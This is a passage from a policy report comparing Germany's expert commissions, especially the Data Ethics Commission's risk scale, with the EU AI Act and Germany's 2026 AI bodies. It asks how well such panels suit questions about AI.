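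Two careful assessors could still assign the same system different levels, because the commission's members listed factors without weights or thresholds and left lawmakers to develop the assessment scheme. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, quotes an immediate warning from the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch that thousands of systems already existed and that several might fall between categories.

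### How the AI Act sorts systems

The commission wanted the EU, rather than Germany, to turn the scale into law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems unregulated. The Act works differently from the German scale, although its levels look similar and there is one fewer.

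The Act mostly assigns risk by field of use. Recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, so the same duties apply to the ranking software at the company with 300 employees as at the provider that serves a whole industry. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, as software that ranks applicants normally does. Assigning risk by field makes it easier for companies to predict which rules apply to them, but the duties can't vary with market power or with how many applications the recruiter really reads. The provider of recruitment software may also check its own compliance, whereas the Data Ethics Commission had considered official approval from Level 3 upwards.

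The two schemes also differ at the top and bottom. Autonomous weapons, the standard example for Level 5, fall outside the Act because it does not apply to military systems. The Act does, however, ban employers from inferring emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews. At the bottom, the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. It therefore does not cover the bank's hand-written points table, although the commission had argued that such a table can do the same harm.

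When the European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, Wendehorst found many of the German panel's points in it, but warned that the similar look of the two risk pyramids should not distract from very important differences. In her view, the draft lacked independent assessment, attention to consumers and society, and rights for the people affected. Lawmakers later added a right to an explanation of certain decisions that employers, banks and authorities make with the help of high-risk systems.

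EU lawmakers also added separate rules for general-purpose models. The German scale rates an application in its setting, so it has no obvious place for a model that people can use to write a letter, screen an applicant or plan a cyberattack. The Data Ethics Commission had disbanded before this became a pressing problem, so it could not revise its scale.

### Did the opinion shape the Act?

The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 mentions the German panel's call for five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban. The mention comes in a passage that argues for common European rules because member states were moving ahead separately. The European Commission's own proposal at that point had only two classes, high-risk and everything else, and it already counted recruitment as always high-risk.

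vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) notes that the German government then asked for a finer gradation. The draft of April 2021 had more than two classes, so the opinion could have reached the European Commission through the German government. It could also have done so through Nemitz, who worked for the European Commission, or Woopen, who chaired the European Group on Ethics, which advises it.

The idea of grading rules by risk was older, though. EU law had long sorted medical devices into risk classes, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment when data processing is likely to be high-risk. Canada issued a directive with four impact levels for automated government decisions in early 2019, and the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended a risk-based approach that June. The choice of five levels also had a precedent, since the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had proposed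 five classes of regulation in a January 2019 study for vzbv, whose head sat on the Data Ethics Commission.

The citation shows that the European Commission had read the proposal, and the later move to more classes makes some influence plausible. The evidence is weaker than for the Driving Commission's influence on section 1e, where the government cited one of the panel's rules as a reason for the clause. The EU would probably have adopted a risk-based law without the German opinion, perhaps with fewer categories.

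### Too strict for industry, too slow for consumers

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation told Meyer that the recommendations sent a "worrying signal" to businesses that they would adopt AI at their own peril. She said that if the EU copied the recommendations, it would set a global standard for how to fail in the digital economy. Meyer points out that the think tank reliably defends the tech industry against heavy regulation and belongs to a network that has taken money from Google and IBM.

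In its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), Bitkom welcomed the rejection of data ownership and the call for better-equipped supervisory authorities. But the association thought the commission's members had treated algorithms as generally risky and neglected their benefits, and complained that they had assigned a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine.

The drinks machine is a poor example because Hansen places it at Level 1, where no special rules apply. Bitkom would have a better case if it asked what it costs a small company to find out that its product belongs there. In Meyer's article, Hansen also responds to the wider charge, saying that regulation helps companies because they then know which guarantees to demand from their suppliers. Industry was not united, since Kempf, who had led Bitkom until 2015, sat on the panel that adopted the recommendations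 by consensus.

In October 2021, vzbv complained that both the European Commission and the German government had fallen well short of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations. It found the draft Act's bans and high-risk list too narrow, partly because they largely ignored financial harm to consumers. It also objected that operators would not have to publish a risk assessment, and that the German government had taken no known step towards the national centre of expertise that the Data Ethics Commission wanted for supervisors. vzbv suspected strong pressure from business. Kelber's office, the BfDI, also regretted that the government's data strategy included hardly any of the proposals.

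Both critics had helped to write the recommendations they were defending, so they were not neutral. The charge of slowness is also a little unfair, since the panel had asked for an EU regulation and the draft came 18 months after the opinion. vzbv acknowledged some progress by then, including the draft's duties on data quality and a proposed EU law on data intermediaries. Its complaint about content is stronger, and Wendehorst made several of the same points. It also mattered that the critics were vzbv and the BfDI, because both had permanent staff who could keep checking what became of the panel's work.

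### The Act's timetable in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026).

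The high-risk duties, the part closest to Levels 3 and 4, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people, with effect from 2 December 2026.

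Recruitment software falls under the earlier of the two dates. Unless the EU moves that date again, employers and their suppliers will have to meet the high-risk rules a little over eight years after the Data Ethics Commission presented its opinion.

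## How does the format fare on AI questions today?

Interest in the German commissions as a model has come from abroad, most clearly from Japan. Mineuchi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2013) examined the Energy Commission's report in a business ethics journal, in *日本はドイツから何を学べるか* ("What can Japan learn from Germany?"). They believed Germany was the first country to treat nuclear energy as an ethical matter and to build a new energy policy on that basis. As far as they knew, Japanese media had covered only the nuclear exit itself. The article does not argue for or against nuclear power.

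They wanted to bring the reasoning behind the report to Japan, which is different from copying the panel. A government can adopt the argument that accident probabilities hold only within their assumptions without convening its own panel to work it out again. They also assumed that the nuclear exit rested on the commission's recommendations, which is doubtful because the direction was largely set before the panel met.

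No one prominent seems to advocate copying the format for AI. The four tests below are therefore this report's own assessment, based on how the three commissions worked and on research about similar panels.

### What governments get from such panels

The sociologists Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz argue in *How Politics Deals with Expert Dissent* (2010) that on moral questions a government may be better off if its appointed experts don't agree on one answer. They studied national ethics councils, which advise on matters such as stem cell research and genetic testing, and drew on interviews in Germany and Austria. If all the experts agree, a parliament seems to take orders when it follows them and to ignore knowledge when it doesn't. If they disagree for respectable reasons, it is clear that the politicians are making the decision. In 2001 the forerunner of the German Ethics Council split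 over importing embryonic stem cells, and the Bundestag then made its own decision to allow imports under strict conditions.

On this view, the Driving Commission helped lawmakers more by admitting that it could not agree on some dilemmas than the Data Ethics Commission did with its 75 unanimous recommendations.

The political scientist Eva Krick has a more favourable view of agreement. In a 2018 article on the energy transition, Krick described the German government's approach as "consensus management", in which it brings organised interests into advisory bodies early so that they accept the result later. *Dealing with the epistemic-democratic tension in policy-making* (Krick 2021) examines when such bodies manage to be both competent and fair to the people affected. It compares two of them, using documents, visits to sessions, and 23 interviews with members, observers and the authorities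 that appointed them.

| | Nuclear waste committee | Climate dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2014 to July 2016 | June 2015 to March 2016 |
| Task | Criteria and a procedure for choosing a storage site | Measures to cut greenhouse gases after 2020 |
| Participants | 34 members from parties, states, research and interest groups | Citizens, interest groups, municipalities and states, in separate forums |
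| Political parties | Eight members from the Bundestag's parties | None |
| Agreement | All voting members but one | About half of almost 100 proposals |
| What followed | A law that only the Left Party opposed | A climate plan without the most ambitious proposals |

Krick attributes the difference largely to the two bodies' mandates. The waste committee only had to agree on how to look for a site, and it left the choice for later. The climate dialogue had to distribute costs, so somebody was bound to lose, and the large industry associations stopped negotiating and lobbied the government directly. The waste committee also included politicians who could carry its result into the Bundestag. The politicians had no formal vote, so 16 researchers and interest group representatives made the final decision.

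Krick acknowledges that two cases cannot establish a rule, and both were chosen because they looked promising. Serving on the committee was also a full-time job for most members in its last year. The one voting member who withheld approval represented BUND, Germany's largest environmental association.

About 15 years before the committee in this case, a panel consisting only of scientists made much the same recommendations on nuclear waste, but politicians did not implement them. The later committee seems to have added more political support than knowledge. If that is true of such panels generally, they are better at winning acceptance for an answer than at finding one, which is a drawback for AI questions that nobody has a good answer to yet.

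The government set up the coal commission in June 2018 to plan the end of coal power. Its 28 members came from environmental groups, companies, unions, science and the coal regions, and all but one approved its compromise. David Löw Beer and colleagues examined the commission's reports, press coverage and statements by the organisations involved, and interviewed 14 members or their deputies. The Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies' *Why Germany's coal compromise failed to end the debate* (2021) reports their finding that a small, informal group conducted most of the final negotiations. The near-unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence of who shaped the deal.

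The researchers also thought the coal exit was too expensive and did too little for the climate. Those judgements depend on how one weighs jobs, money and emissions. Their complaint about responsibility is easier to check, by comparing the laws with the commission's report. Ministers kept citing the agreement even where their bills departed from it, and so avoided defending their own choices. Bogner and Menz would expect something close to this from a consensus.

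### Germany's AI bodies in 2026

Germany's 2025 coalition agreement devoted one sentence to a new expert commission on competition and AI. The economics ministry appointed 15 people, although the list at the start of the final report has only 14. Eleven came mainly from companies, investment and business associations, and four from universities. Nobody represented consumers, employees or the churches. In the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (April 2026), economics minister Katherina Reiche describes the task as making practical recommendations and having "no academic debates of principle".

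Rupprecht Podszun, a law professor and one of three co-chairs, recalls that the chairs first asked themselves whether Germany needed another commission. A parliamentary study commission had already produced about 800 pages on AI in 2020. The chairs responded by cutting the new panel's term from a year to six months. Its members met five times, for at most two and a half hours each time, and had to agree on recommendations by the end of each meeting. They published these without waiting for the final report. The panel spent at most twelve and a half hours in meetings to produce 20 recommendations, while the Data Ethics Commission had met for at least two days every month.

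The commission's members distinguished rules that keep markets open from rules that serve other purposes. They wanted the first kind strictly enforced, especially against dominant digital platforms, and closer scrutiny of AI partnerships and takeovers of staff. They put data protection law and the AI Act in the second group and asked for simpler rules, longer transition periods and a moratorium on new EU digital legislation.

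Podszun acknowledges that the mandate excluded AI's effects on jobs, consumer law, democracy and individuals, such as people who use a chatbot as a therapist. The panel therefore recommended loosening the AI Act without having studied most of the harms that the Act is meant to prevent. No companion panel was asked to examine the Act's benefits, which might have justified having an economic commission set out only its costs. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July, three months after the report, but this is weak evidence of the commission's influence, because the amendment was already under negotiation when the members asked the government to extend it.

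The government next opted for a standing body. On 8 June the National Security Council, which Chancellor Merz chairs, decided to found an AI safety institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to pool the state's capacity to analyse what modern models can do and what risks they bring. It began as a virtual institution with a core at the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The core was working by early August. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, without a photo call, as the news agency dpa-AFX noted in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

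The institute has no regulatory powers, and its remit and legal form are still undecided. The Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, while proposals in the German debate would add chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over AI. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, partly because of staff pay.

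The Chancellery also set up an AI task force, which will first take stock of the government's existing AI measures, as *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026) reported on 1 July. Podszun has complained that Germany has plenty of AI strategies but no priorities, so he would probably approve.

These bodies deal with competitiveness, security and coordination, while the German Ethics Council still handles the question of which decisions people should keep for themselves. Its March 2023 opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), examines AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. In each field, the Council asked whether the technology widens or narrows people's ability to direct their own lives, and it insisted that machines cannot bear responsibility. In June 2026, the Council turned to the subject of children online.

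The journalist Daniel Leisegang thinks the government has shown less interest in such questions. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (2026), a commentary on the Digital Summit in November, he complains that the government again talked about growth and the use of data and missed a chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.

### Speed

The Energy Commission took about eight weeks to report, the Driving Commission nine months and the Data Ethics Commission fifteen. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). At that rate, Google alone would have released four or five models before even the Energy Commission reported.

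Many questions stay the same when a new model comes out, though. An authority that switches to Gemini 4 Neon from its predecessor still faces the question of whether it may refuse someone benefits without an official reading the file. The Data Ethics Commission's distinction between software that informs a decision and software that makes one is still useful, but its five-level scale does not fit general-purpose models. A panel's work probably stays useful longer when it decides what people are owed than when it classifies products.

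A standing body is not necessarily faster either. The president of the Bundestag asked the Ethics Council for its opinion on humans and machines in October 2020. The Council took 29 months, almost twice as long as the Data Ethics Commission, and ChatGPT appeared four months before it finished.

Most of the delay comes after a panel has reported. For the EU's rules on recruitment software, that wait is more than eight years. Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) calls it plausible, though not certain, that AI will match or surpass people in nearly all cognitive abilities between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. If the recommendations in an opinion presented today took as long to become binding, they would apply from early 2035, in the middle of that period.

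Chancellor Merz has argued for both speed and patience. At the Digital Summit he saw no reason for haste at any price, even though AI often develops faster than politicians can act, according to *Merz: KI muss sich an menschlichen Werten orientieren* (2026). On the same day, *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported that he wanted Germany and Europe to move faster in the AI race. The two positions are compatible if companies should move quickly while lawmakers take time to think. But whoever appoints a commission has to set its deadline, and a minister who regards AI mainly as a race will set a short one.

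### Jurisdiction

Germany could shut down reactors because they were on its soil, and driverless cars need a permit to operate there. Podszun cites an April 2026 headline in *The Economist* that described AI development worldwide as dependent on five men: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg. None of them runs a German company. A commission in Berlin could draft conditions for training or releasing a model, but no German office issues a licence that the government could attach them to. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market.

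The Driving Commission also had the advantage of including carmakers that would have to follow the rules. An AI panel could invite the large American developers, but they have less reason to care about its conclusions.

Still, much of the debate about AI concerns its use, and much of that use happens under German control. If a panel concluded that no child should receive psychotherapy from a chatbot alone, Germany could bind its clinics, health insurers and schools to this at once. It could do much less about a teenager who turns to a general-purpose chatbot at home, where it would depend on EU law and the developer. Controlling use within Germany does nothing against dangers that arise from use elsewhere, such as a cyberattack that someone abroad prepares with a model no German authority has examined.

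### Access

The Energy Commission did not have to inspect reactors, because the Reactor Safety Commission was doing so at the same time. The Driving Commission's members could at least ride in experimental cars. A day of hearings is a poor way to learn about an AI model, because its behaviour depends on what users ask of it and the developer decides how much outsiders see. Somebody has to test the model, and they need time, computing power and preferably more access than ordinary customers get.

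More material would not be enough. Krick found that participants in the climate dialogue largely ignored the studies a research institute had prepared for them, and that many considered the studies too numerous and complex. The nuclear waste committee made better use of about 100 outside reports, but many of its members had worked on the subject for decades. Few people have comparable experience with AI models that are a few months old.

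The new safety institute could help by testing models for an ethics panel, much as the Reactor Safety Commission inspected plants in 2011. How well this works will depend on developers' cooperation, since an institute without regulatory powers presumably cannot force them to open their systems. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups want the institute kept clearly separate from the regulators so that developers trust it. Even good tests would leave the ethical question open. The Energy Commission recommended closing the reactors even though the inspection had been fairly favourable.

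### Independence

Whoever appoints a commission chooses both its members and its question, and the question may matter more. Podszun says that members of the competition panel served as individuals, and that their interests overlapped but not, in his perception, in an improper or hidden way, though as co-chair he is not the best judge of that. Even if the ministry had added a trade unionist and a consumer advocate, they would have faced a mandate about competitiveness, under which the panel did not discuss jobs or consumer law.

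The Ethics Council is better protected. The Bundestag and the government each propose half of its 26 members, who serve four-year terms, and the Council can take up a subject even if no minister wants it to.

Still, there is a serious case for keeping advisers close to the government. A minister who has asked a question has some reason to act on the answer, while a detached body can publish for years without effect. Krick observes that detached bodies tend to know less about what a government needs and have less influence on its policy. The waste committee took a middle position. Both chambers of parliament chose its members jointly, which kept the selection out of a minister's hands while connecting the committee to the people who would write the law. The federal government attended only as an observer, and anyone could watch the plenary sessions on video.

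### A temporary body with a permanent successor

At the United Nations, a temporary panel on AI led to a standing one. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel. Member states promised one that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established it in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and report every year, so they can correct assessments that new models have made outdated.

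The advisory body deserves only part of the credit. Diplomats were already negotiating the compact while it was doing its work, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had long been an obvious model. Its successor also has a narrower task, which is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, so it is again up to states to decide what they ought to do about AI.
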